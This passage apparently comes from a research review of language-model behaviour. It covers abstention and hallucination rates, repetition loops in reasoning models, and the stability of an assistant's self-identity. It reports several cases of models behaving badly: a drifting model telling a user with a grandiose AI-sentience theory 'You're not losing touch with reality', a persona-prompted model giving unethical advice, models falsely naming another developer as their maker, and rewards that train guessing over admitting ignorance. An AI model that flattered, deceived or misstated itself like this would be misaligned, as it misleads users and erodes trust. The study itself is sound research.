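| Filter using P(True) | 16 | 5 | +0.024 | 4 | 7 | −0.031 |
| Trained checker | 26 | 4 | +0.042 | 5 | 4 | −0.012 |
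| Always "IDK" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every method removed most of the errors, and every method also gave up at least two-fifths of the right answers on TriviaQA and about two-thirds on NQ-Open. On NQ-Open, none of them beat a model that never answers. (The automatic grader was too strict, which makes all the methods look worse than they are. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that it had marked wrong turned out to be right. Correcting those left the checker's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged and its NQ-Open score still slightly below zero.)

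The checker's success suggests that the network holds information about its answers that its own true-or-false judgement does not reflect. On TriviaQA, the original model's P(True) scored 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the checker scored 0.85. Terven and colleagues also used the checker's 8,000 labels to readjust P(True), but this brought no improvement, so the labels helped only when training could draw on the rest of the network. Part of the checker's gain could also come from learning which kinds of question are hard, which is useful but does not show what the model has stored.

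Some of the checker's ability to rank answers carried over to the new dataset, NQ-Open, where it scored 0.79, compared with 0.65 for P(True). But the ranking didn't convert reliably into probabilities. At the 85% threshold, at most 15% of the answers it released should have been wrong, but 34% were. Ranking answers by how doubtful they are isn't enough to set a threshold, and a threshold that suits one set of questions may be wrong for the next.

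The reinforcement learning results varied too much between training runs to show whether changes such as training each question at several thresholds are worth making, but the experiment does reveal one obstacle. The method samples several responses to a question and makes each more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the average of the others. A right answer earns exactly one point more than a wrong one at every threshold. If all eight responses attempt an answer, raising the threshold from 60% to 90% lowers every reward by 0.3, so the comparison doesn't change. The threshold affects learning only if at least one response is "IDK". With two right answers, five wrong ones and one "IDK", the "IDK" beats the average of the others by 0.31 points at a threshold of 60% and by 0.61 at 90%. A model that almost never abstains therefore produces almost no examples from which it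 can learn when to abstain.

In earlier experiments on the same model, Terven and colleagues compared a reward that penalises errors with one that treats errors and abstentions alike. Under the scoring rule with penalties, the model trained with the penalty scored +0.034 on TriviaQA and −0.037 on NQ-Open, while the other scored −0.133 and −0.347. These results directly support the claim that all-or-nothing rewards train models to guess, at least in a model of this size.

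### How often leading models decline

All of these experiments used small open models. The most informative public test of the largest commercial models is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models independently of their developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the company replaced it with a harder version of 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and a language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

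The benchmark's hallucination rate has an unusual definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question that the model answers correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one half the time, not that half of its answers are false. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

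On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the most knowledgeable model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. This implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, or about one in eight of those it attempts. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, is therefore about 57%, with a few points of uncertainty from rounding. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate at 4%.

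A model that always declined to answer would have a rate of zero, so these rates don't show that Gemini 4 is fourteen times as reliable as Fable 5.2. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy on this benchmark rises strongly with size among open models, so LFM3-1.7B probably gets its low rate by declining most of the questions.

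The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and declines the other 9, for a rate of 57%. If it then learned the answers to the 9 it had declined, it would still give 12 wrong answers, but its rate would be 100%. The rate is most useful for comparing models that know about the same amount.

Two of Anthropic's models come close to that condition. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 65.4% accuracy and a 63.6% hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5, and 67.2% and 72.6% for Fable 5.1. For every 100 questions, the newer model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score was the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives a hallucination rate of 50% for Opus 5, up 14 points from its predecessor, because it answers more often when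 it is uncertain.

OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. If GPT-6 Astra had only become more reluctant to answer, its accuracy should have fallen. It may have become better at recognising what it doesn't know, or it may have learned enough new facts to offset the right answers it lost through caution. The two published figures aren't enough to tell which.

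These differences are far too large for a lack of knowledge to explain. Among models that know similar amounts, readiness to answer varies with the developer's choices, so pretraining does not make a high hallucination rate inevitable. The best models have also improved quickly on the trade-off as a whole. When the benchmark was new, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above zero. A year later, the top score is 67, on questions chosen to be harder.

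### What would settle the question

The most direct way to tell whether a model registers what it does not know or is just cautious in general is to make it answer the questions it declined. The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published allow a rough version of this test. When GPT-5-mini was free to decline, it answered 37% of the questions and was right on 43% of those. Telling it to guess raised its overall accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had declined. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 was right on about 55% of the questions it chose to answer and about 27% of those it had declined. General caution would have made the two figures equal for each model, so both models were much better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. Claude also declined a fair number of questions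 that it could have answered correctly.

The same calculation for Gemini 4 would show how many correct answers it loses by declining questions to keep its hallucination rate at 4%. If it got almost none of its declined questions right when forced to answer, it would be close to the ideal of answering the questions it can and declining the rest.

Even that result would not show where the signal comes from. A developer can teach an assistant that questions about minor officials or obscure football matches are risky, and the assistant could decline sensibly without registering anything about its own memory. The features Ferrando found count against this explanation, but they came from two fairly small models and a few kinds of names.

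In a stricter experiment, researchers could add invented people to the pretraining corpus, mentioning some once and others a hundred times, and leave out a third group with similar names. They could then check whether the base model's internal state differs between people whose birthdays it can give and the rest. Next they would train one copy of the model to decline birthdays it can't give and a second copy to decline the same number at random, then ask both about the people's employers and home towns.

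If the first copy declined the employer questions it would have got wrong, and the signal measured in the base model predicted which ones, pretraining would have supplied the signal and post-training would only have taught the model to express it. If the first copy did no better than the second, it would have learned something specific to birthdays, or just a habit of declining. The people mentioned once would be the most informative group, because the model may recognise their names without knowing the fact it is asked for, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently recognised Karpathy's name without knowing his papers.

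## Does looping disappear with scale, better data and sampling?

Repetition loops persist in some newer models. Instruction tuning made Llama 2 repeat itself far less, and Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that some instruction-tuned models hardly looped at all on competition mathematics. But reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, looped heavily even when they came from the same families.

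Each explanation of looping makes a different prediction. If greedy decoding causes it, sampling should end the loops. If the training data cause it, models trained on the same text should loop about equally often. If it depends on what a network manages to learn, a small model should loop more than a large one trained on the same text. If the likelihood objective causes it, training with a different objective should reduce it.

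### Loops on competition mathematics

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. They used a strict criterion because a looser one, 10 tokens appearing 10 times, flagged 49% of one model's responses instead of 4%, and nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the working needed repeatedly.

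| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Looping fell as the temperature rose, and larger models looped less within each family. The most informative comparison is between QwQ-32B and the OpenThinker3 models, which were distilled from it by training on reasoning it had written. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop exactly as often as the teacher under the same decoding rule. With greedy decoding, the smaller student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. Both models used the same decoding rule and the teacher wrote the training text, so neither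 can explain the gap. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

Models generally looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The Phi-4 models, however, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, then got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Phi-4-reasoning-plus had received some reinforcement learning on top of distillation, and it looped about as often as the version without it. This is only weak evidence against blaming the likelihood objective, because the extra training was light.

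Shrinking a network makes looping worse. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, removed parts of a Llama model and fine-tuned what remained on Alpaca, the same low-repetition data that had reduced looping in Llama 2. Under greedy decoding, the share of repetitive continuations rose from 27% in the original model to 63% in the smaller ones. The increase supports the view that capacity matters, since the fine-tuning data should have lowered the rate.

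### When the right step is hard to learn

In one AIME problem, twelve letters are paired at random into six two-letter words. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word's letters are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text off where the final loop began and had OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher each continue from there 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's.

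Proposition 3.1 in the paper describes how this could happen. Suppose a piece of reasoning can reach n kinds of point, all equally common, and each has its own correct next step. The training text takes that step with probability 1 − p. With probability p it does something easy instead, such as restating a known fact. If the model can't tell the n kinds of point apart, its average loss is

−p log q₀ − (1 − p) × (1/n) × Σ log qᵢ

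where q₀ is the probability it gives the easy step and qᵢ the probability it gives the i-th hard step. The loss is lowest when q₀ = p and every qᵢ = (1 − p)/n, which is simply how often each step occurs on average.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the training text moves forward 70% of the time. The model has to split that 70% five ways, so each hard step gets 0.14, while the easy step keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore picks the restatement. The restatement adds nothing that would help the model find the right step, so at the next decision it picks the restatement again. A model that recognised the right step would give it 0.7 and move on. (With only two candidates, each hard step would get 0.35, so greedy decoding would at least go forward. At p = 0.3 the loop needs three or more.)

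Each explanation of repetition accounts for part of this example. The easy step comes from the data, minimizing cross-entropy means spreading the remaining probability, and greedy decoding always picks the option with a 30% chance. But these probabilities are the most accurate ones available to a model that can't tell the cases apart, so the objective is not simply at fault.

To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a network with 85 million parameters on walks through the branching puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan used. At each point, the walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. When the puzzle had five long paths, the network couldn't learn which one to take. Under greedy decoding, it often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of puzzles, compared with 20% for picking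 a path at random. When the paths were shorter, the network learned to choose the right one and stopped looping.

### What a higher temperature can and can't fix

In the worked example, the model would choose the restatement 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 30% of the time at a temperature of 1. The higher temperature breaks the loop, but the model would still choose the right step only 14% of the time, when it should choose it 70% of the time. If every other choice leads back to the same point, the model needs about seven attempts on average, compared with 1.4 for a perfect learner. Raising the temperature further hardly helps, because with six options it can't raise the probability of the right step above one in six.

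The trained network behaved similarly. When the training walks also explored wrong paths, the network's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal 72% of the time. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students also wrote longer responses than their teacher on the AIME problems, even though most of the loops had disappeared.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) suggests that much of the looping also remains with sampling. It counts failed attempts at AIME 2025 in which a model kept returning to a line of reasoning it had already rejected. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share was 83% with greedy decoding and 48% with nucleus sampling. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 52% and 38%.

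Temperature works much better against a second kind of loop that Pipis and colleagues describe, in which the model moves forward but keeps making the same mistake. They trained a network on random walks that took one of five paths and started again after each dead end. The network learned probabilities close to the correct 20% for each path, but its small errors tended to favour the same paths on every visit. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to those paths and solved 44% of the puzzles. Sampling solved about 99%, with walks no longer than those it was trained on.

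Greedy decoding causes most of the looping in that case. A perfect model would give five options equal probability, so a decoder that always broke the tie the same way would take one path forever. Changing the training data also prevented the looping. When the training walks slightly favoured untried paths, greedy decoding solved every puzzle without revisiting any path.

### Why repeats lead to more repeats

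Once a loop has started, it gets harder to leave. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Learning to Break the Loop* by repeating sentences up to 100 times in the context of a 750-million-parameter network trained on Wikipedia. More than 90% of a sentence's tokens were more probable the second time it appeared than the first. The probabilities kept rising with each repeat, as Holtzman and colleagues had seen in GPT-2, before eventually levelling off. They rose even for random strings, but faster and higher for ordinary sentences. Greedy decoding produces sentences to which the model already assigns high probability, so it picks the ones most likely to become loops.

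Larger models show the same effect. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1, and ten repeats made a sentence much more probable in every model tested. The effect also appears in speech models. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into the output of models that listen and speak at the same time. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models repeated it over the next 20 seconds.

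A perfect predictor might do this too. Suppose one training text in a thousand repeats itself forever, and in all the others each further repeat has a 30% chance. After six repeats in a row, the probability that the text is one of the endless ones has risen from 0.1% to about 58%, and after eight it is 94%. So although people rarely write such texts, another repeat is very likely after eight in a row.

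Pipis and colleagues found this pattern when they made 0.1% of their training walks endless loops. The network's probability of turning back rose towards 1 as a loop went on, whereas it stayed roughly constant when the network was trained without those walks. This weakens the objection to the data account that models repeat far more than their training text does. A tiny amount of extreme repetition in the training data may be enough to keep a loop going once something else has started it.

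Researchers have also identified parts of the network that copy earlier text. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more probable. If "Homarus" came before "gammarus" once, an induction head makes "gammarus" more probable the next time "Homarus" appears. In 2025, Tatsuya Hiraoka and Kentaro Inui identified "repetition neurons" and showed that changing their activity changes the probability of repeated tokens.

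These findings don't settle whether the data or the network is responsible, because the data shape the network's circuits. Vera Zúñiga cites work showing that whether induction heads form depends on how often word pairs repeat in the corpus. Copying is also useful, so a developer can't just remove it.

The start of a loop is easier to disrupt. Lee and colleagues found where each loop began, replaced its first two tokens with other highly ranked candidates, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 27% to 11% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under sampling. The sampling result is weaker evidence because drawing a new sample would have fixed most of those outputs anyway.

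### Circular reasoning

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems meant to provoke loops, including long division, logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. They separated loops of digits from loops of statements. The table shows some of their results at a temperature of 0.6.

| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 45% |
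| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base model | 21% | 2% |

Duan and colleagues' figures show statement loops becoming rarer with model size in both families, and only digit loops show no such pattern. Yet they report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis. They also applied a mild repetition penalty to the open models, while Pipis used none.

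The digit loops are the weaker measurement. The test counts more than 500 tokens of repeating digits as a loop, but one of the published sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes each digit as a separate token, the test could count this correct answer as a loop.

Statement loops are rare in the base and instruction-tuned models and common in many of the reasoning models, which fits the idea that reasoning data teach models to restate and backtrack. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced these loops from 61% to 4% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

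Before a statement loop begins, the model typically repeats the same ideas in different words and starts many sentences with "But" or "Wait". Duan and colleagues trained a detector on the network's internal state. It gave a warning before 64–76% of loops, on average more than 1,300 tokens ahead, but also raised a false alarm on 24–34% of normal responses. Once the loop was under way, the network attended more and more to its own recent repeats.

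That last observation is a correlation, but *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. The method detects a loop and deletes the repeated passage from the stored context, so the network can no longer attend to it. On prompts designed to cause loops, this reduced the looping rate by more than 90 percentage points.

### Editing a single neuron

Instruction-tuned models can still loop. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested four of Google's Gemma 4 models on requests for long factual lists. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. With its reasoning mode off and ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.7, it looped in seven of eight attempts at this list.

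Reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed all 13 loops in the 128 responses that the researchers used to choose the edit. On new prompts and random seeds, it reduced loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 responses, and three of those four were absent before the edit. In two larger models, editing three neurons cut loops from 18 to 2 in one, and editing 1,062 neurons cut them from 13 to 3 in the other. Across all four models, the selected edits cut loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new responses, though most of the new prompts were rewordings of the old ones. In the 26-billion-parameter model, the edit did no better than random edits of the same size.

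The ranking of important neurons also changed from one loop to the next, so the experiment doesn't point to a single circuit behind repetition. Removing a loop didn't always produce an answer. When allowed longer outputs, the two larger models often spent thousands of tokens correcting themselves about a fact, such as the title of a television episode, without settling on an answer. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the models lack the fact, which this kind of edit can't supply.

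If so, some loops and some hallucinations have the same cause. A model that doesn't know the 48th constellation can't continue the list correctly, and repeating the last name is easy. An assistant that could say "I can't remember the rest" would avoid both repeating and inventing names.

### Same corpus, different loops

Vera Zúñiga compared 17 models to test whether the corpus alone determines how a model loops. The Pythia and GPT-Neo models were trained on the same corpus, but their results in the two-token test differed consistently across sizes. The four Pythia models ended up endlessly repeating one token on 37% to 80% of the 96 random starting pairs, compared with at most 5% for the three GPT-Neo models. Mamba, which has a different architecture, behaved like GPT-Neo. Since GPT-Neo and Pythia are both Transformers, the broad type of architecture can't be the whole explanation.

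The study also compares Pythia-410M with a version trained on the same corpus with near-duplicates removed. The rate was similar, at 46% for the original and 43% for the deduplicated version. But the second model went through its smaller corpus about one and a half times, which reintroduced some repetition into its training data.

This is a small observational study, and the models also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and data order. Nobody has shown that the two-token test predicts loops in ordinary text. The study gives some reason to doubt that the corpus alone determines the outcome, but the gap between OpenThinker3 and its teacher is a much stronger reason.

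### An experiment to separate the explanations

The data account best explains why loops returned with reasoning models, whose training text is full of restatements and fresh starts. It doesn't explain why small models loop more than large ones trained on the same text. Errors in learning explain both that and the effect of difficulty, although the detailed mechanism comes from a toy puzzle. Decoding strongly affects whether a loop starts, but has much less effect on whether a model that avoids looping makes progress. The likelihood objective is the weakest of the four explanations, because the loss rewards the copying and hedging that a limited model needs to predict its data.

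A better test would train small and large models from scratch on four versions of the same reasoning text, then run each model with greedy decoding and with sampling. The first version would be unaltered. The second would leave out the restatements and fresh starts. The third would keep them but add short hints before the steps that models find hard, a remedy Pipis and colleagues propose. The fourth would make both changes.

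If the data account is right, removing the restatements should end most loops at both sizes, and the hints should make little difference. If errors in learning are the main cause, the hints should end most loops even with the restatements left in, and they should help the small models more. Training further copies with a penalty on their own repeats would test the role of the training objective. Those copies would need to solve more problems as well as loop less, because a model can avoid exact repeats and still rephrase the same doubt until it runs out of tokens.

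## How stable is an assistant's description of itself?

A self-description can only be wrong by comparison with something else, unlike a repetition loop, which is a failure whatever the model is supposed to be. An assistant may get a fact about itself wrong, such as who developed it, slip out of the character it had when the conversation began, or describe itself in one way and act in another. These inconsistencies can occur separately. For example, an assistant could name its developer correctly every time and still take risks that it says it avoids.

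How stable we can expect an assistant to be depends partly on what post-training does. If the persona selection model is right and post-training refines a character the network could already write, a conversation that suits another character could bring that character back. If post-training instead builds something the base model lacked, the result could be more stable, but it could also fail in situations the training never covered. Knowing where the Assistant comes from is therefore not enough to tell how stable it is.

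### Traits that form early in pretraining

Much of the evidence on origins uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. To find the one for rudeness, researchers prompt the model to be rude, then to be polite, and record its average activity at one layer each time. The vector is the rude average minus the polite average. If it captures the trait, adding it to the model's activity while the model writes should make the output ruder.

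In May 2026, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* applied this method to 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at different points in its pretraining. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue text about what Alex would do. They looked for four traits: evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. Vectors that could steer the model appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherent sentences. Steering towards evil reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, but humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

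Vectors from these early copies also steered the finished assistant, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always score close to zero, so 0.3 is a loose but real resemblance. Preference alignment was the stage that made the finished model harder to steer towards evil and sycophancy. Most of this held in a second model, Apertus-8B, but evil vectors taken before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

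These results support the view that post-training builds on what a model learned in pretraining. But rude, cruel and flattering people appear in any large corpus, so it isn't surprising that a base model represents those traits. The four traits are also only part of the Assistant's character.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the whole character. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles ranging from editor to ghost. In each role, a model answered the same 240 questions under five versions of the role's instructions. Lu's team averaged the network's activity over the answers in which the model had taken on the role, then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to figures such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant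 was almost at the consultants' end. This led them to define the Assistant Axis as

average activity as the default Assistant − average activity across the other roles

Pushing a model away from the Assistant end of the axis changed how it described itself. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed it along the axis, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. A stronger push often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

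They then took the axis from finished versions of Gemma and Llama, added it to the corresponding base models, and had those models complete openings such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the base models wrote more often about supportive professions such as therapy and consulting, and less often about religious purposes. So before post-training, the direction is already associated, mostly with helpful human professionals. Lu and colleagues conclude that the association with being an AI comes later. If they are right, that would help explain why an assistant might claim to have a birthplace or, like the Claude model that ran a shop, to wear a blazer. The experiment doesn't show that a base model contains a ready-made Assistant, though, because the researchers had to find the axis in the finished models first.

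### What only post-trained models do

Some evidence on the other side comes from *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026). Jack Lindsey also co-wrote the papers on the persona selection model and the Assistant Axis. The study measured the entropy of a model's predictions, which is its uncertainty about the next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and 1.79 when six tokens are equally likely. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages. Those two kinds of text differ in many ways besides their author, so a fairer test used five models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was given all the answers, and its entropy was lowest on its own.

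G. and Lindsey's explanation is close to saying that a model's own text is simply the text it finds most predictable. They found an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, and raising it artificially made the model less certain about what came next. Base models also have a form of this mechanism, since their entropy falls as they write unsurprising text at a low temperature. But they seem to show no difference between their own writing and that of other models.

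The Llama comparison is weak evidence for that last point, because the base model read answers written by the post-trained version rather than its own. OLMo-3 32B gives a better test, since each checkpoint read its own text. The base model showed essentially no gap in uncertainty between its own text and other models' text. After instruction tuning, the model was less uncertain about its own text, but only when that text appeared in the Assistant's turn. Preference alignment extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text without chat formatting, and reinforcement learning widened the gap. Across several model families, the gap also grew with size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 at about 70 billion.

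Post-trained models also seem to choose a subject before they begin to write. When G. and Lindsey asked Llama 50 times to think of a food and explain its appeal, the post-trained version picked the same food much more often than the base model did. When they started the answer with a different food, the post-trained version's entropy rose, while the base model's fell. This fits poorly with the idea that a chatbot playing twenty questions never chooses an object, although an open request for a food differs from keeping a secret over many turns.

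When the researchers instructed all five models to write as a pirate or a scientist, each was still least uncertain about its own text, though the effect was strongest for the default Assistant. This suggests that the effect isn't simply the network coming to identify with the Assistant. Instruction tuning and preference alignment were also enough to produce it, although in this case neither trained the model on text it was writing at the time. G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop in which training makes the model confident in the Assistant's turns, the confident text contains few surprises, and the lack of surprises makes the model more confident still.

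The two lines of evidence are compatible. Pretraining supplies the traits and the helpful professional character, and post-training makes the network process its own turns differently from other speakers' turns. The persona selection model explains the Assistant's character well but this difference in processing less well.

### Naming the right developer

Chatbots' confusion about their own identity became a public issue when Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI had developed it. Users suspected that Spark was a copy, and iFlytek blamed overlapping training data. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) later tested 27 models with 77 questions and found that seven misidentified themselves. By then, Spark gave a correct, standard answer about its identity.

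To check for copying, Li and colleagues compared how often the models used different parts of speech. The confused models had distinct profiles, so the team concluded that the models were hallucinating and had not copied another model. This test can rule out a rebranded ChatGPT, but not a model that learned the sentence "I am ChatGPT" from a modest number of ChatGPT's answers in its training data, because those answers would hardly change its grammar.

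*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's stated identity is easy to change. Developers who use a model directly, rather than through a chat website, can leave out the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Without one, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both called themselves Claude 2.0 when asked the same leading question about Claude. In a less direct test, the researchers gave GPT-4o a list of words such as "me" and "they" and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Claude" beside each. GPT-4o treated "GPT" as itself in 99% of items when given one line stating that it was ChatGPT, but in only 0.1% when the line stated that it was Claude.

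The most recent figures come from Krishna and Jain, who asked models disguised questions about their identity. In one, the model had to complete a label for a museum exhibit about itself, set 50 years in the future, that began "This creation was developed by". If a model avoided answering, it faced up to three more direct follow-ups. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74% and Kimi-K2.5 in 61%. GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama-3.3-70B almost never did. An AI judged all the conversations, and Krishna and Jain found that it sometimes confused direct claims with hedged ones, so small differences between models are unreliable.

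One explanation is that the training data contain other models' outputs. Some are collected by accident with other web text, and some developers use them deliberately, for distillation. Krishna and Jain found that most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, as distillation from leading models would produce. They describe this evidence as correlational. The pattern could also arise because people write about those three companies more than about most others.

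The other explanation, which doesn't require copying, is that a company collects its corpus before the model exists. The model therefore can't learn its own name from that text, just as it can't learn the birthday of someone the corpus never mentions. It can learn only how AI assistants in general introduce themselves, and the most likely name is a famous one. Li and colleagues similarly write that models don't know what they are unless they learn it in training.

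Some of the cases they collected fit this account better than distillation. GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3, a model that existing text could have described. When users asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. It seems unlikely that Google trained its model to imitate Baidu's, but Wenxin would have been a natural guess for the name of an AI assistant that speaks Chinese.

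Both explanations can be true, because a model that hasn't learned its correct name may give a wrong one, and other models' outputs in the training data make certain wrong names more likely. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same network, one on a corpus with chatbot outputs and one on a corpus without them. If only the copy trained with chatbot outputs misnamed itself, those outputs would be the cause. If the other copy also gave a famous name, ordinary writing about AI would be enough to cause the error.

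In either case, the fault seems easy to reduce. Direct false claims fell from 61% in Kimi-K2.5 to 11% in Kimi-K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers strengthened the models' identity training but couldn't confirm it. A model's name is a single fact that a developer can teach with examples or state in the system prompt.

### Slipping out of character

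In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that characters assigned in a system prompt faded within eight rounds of conversation, which they attributed to the network's declining attention to the prompt. Lu and colleagues asked whether the default Assistant, which needs no such prompt, also fades.

Other AI models played users and held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three open models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In one example, a simulated user became convinced of having discovered a new theory of AI sentience. The user mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

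Much of the drift seems to be a response to what the user has just written rather than a gradual slide. The content of the latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved since the previous one. A model can also return to the Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues opened one conversation with a prompt that turned Qwen into a broker of insider information, and it gave unethical advice for several turns. After a run of ordinary how-to questions, it was back near the Assistant end, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated trials.

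The model was also more likely to answer a harmful question when its first reply in the conversation was further from the Assistant end, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5. The particular role matters too, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied much longer conversations, in which a programmer and a coding agent work together for hours. They took a Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns, copied it at 12 points, and asked each copy a few unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. They used copies so that earlier questions couldn't affect later answers. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 3, with 3 for the reserved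 manner of a standard assistant ("I don't have preferences") and 0 for an answer without that reserve ("Python").

The real session lowered the score by at least 0.3 points in 17 of 23 models from ten organisations. Among the models tested at all 12 points, the change ranged from a rise of 0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to a drop of 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning models did no better or worse than others. In a later test, Claude Opus 5's score dropped by 1.20 and GPT-6's hardly changed.

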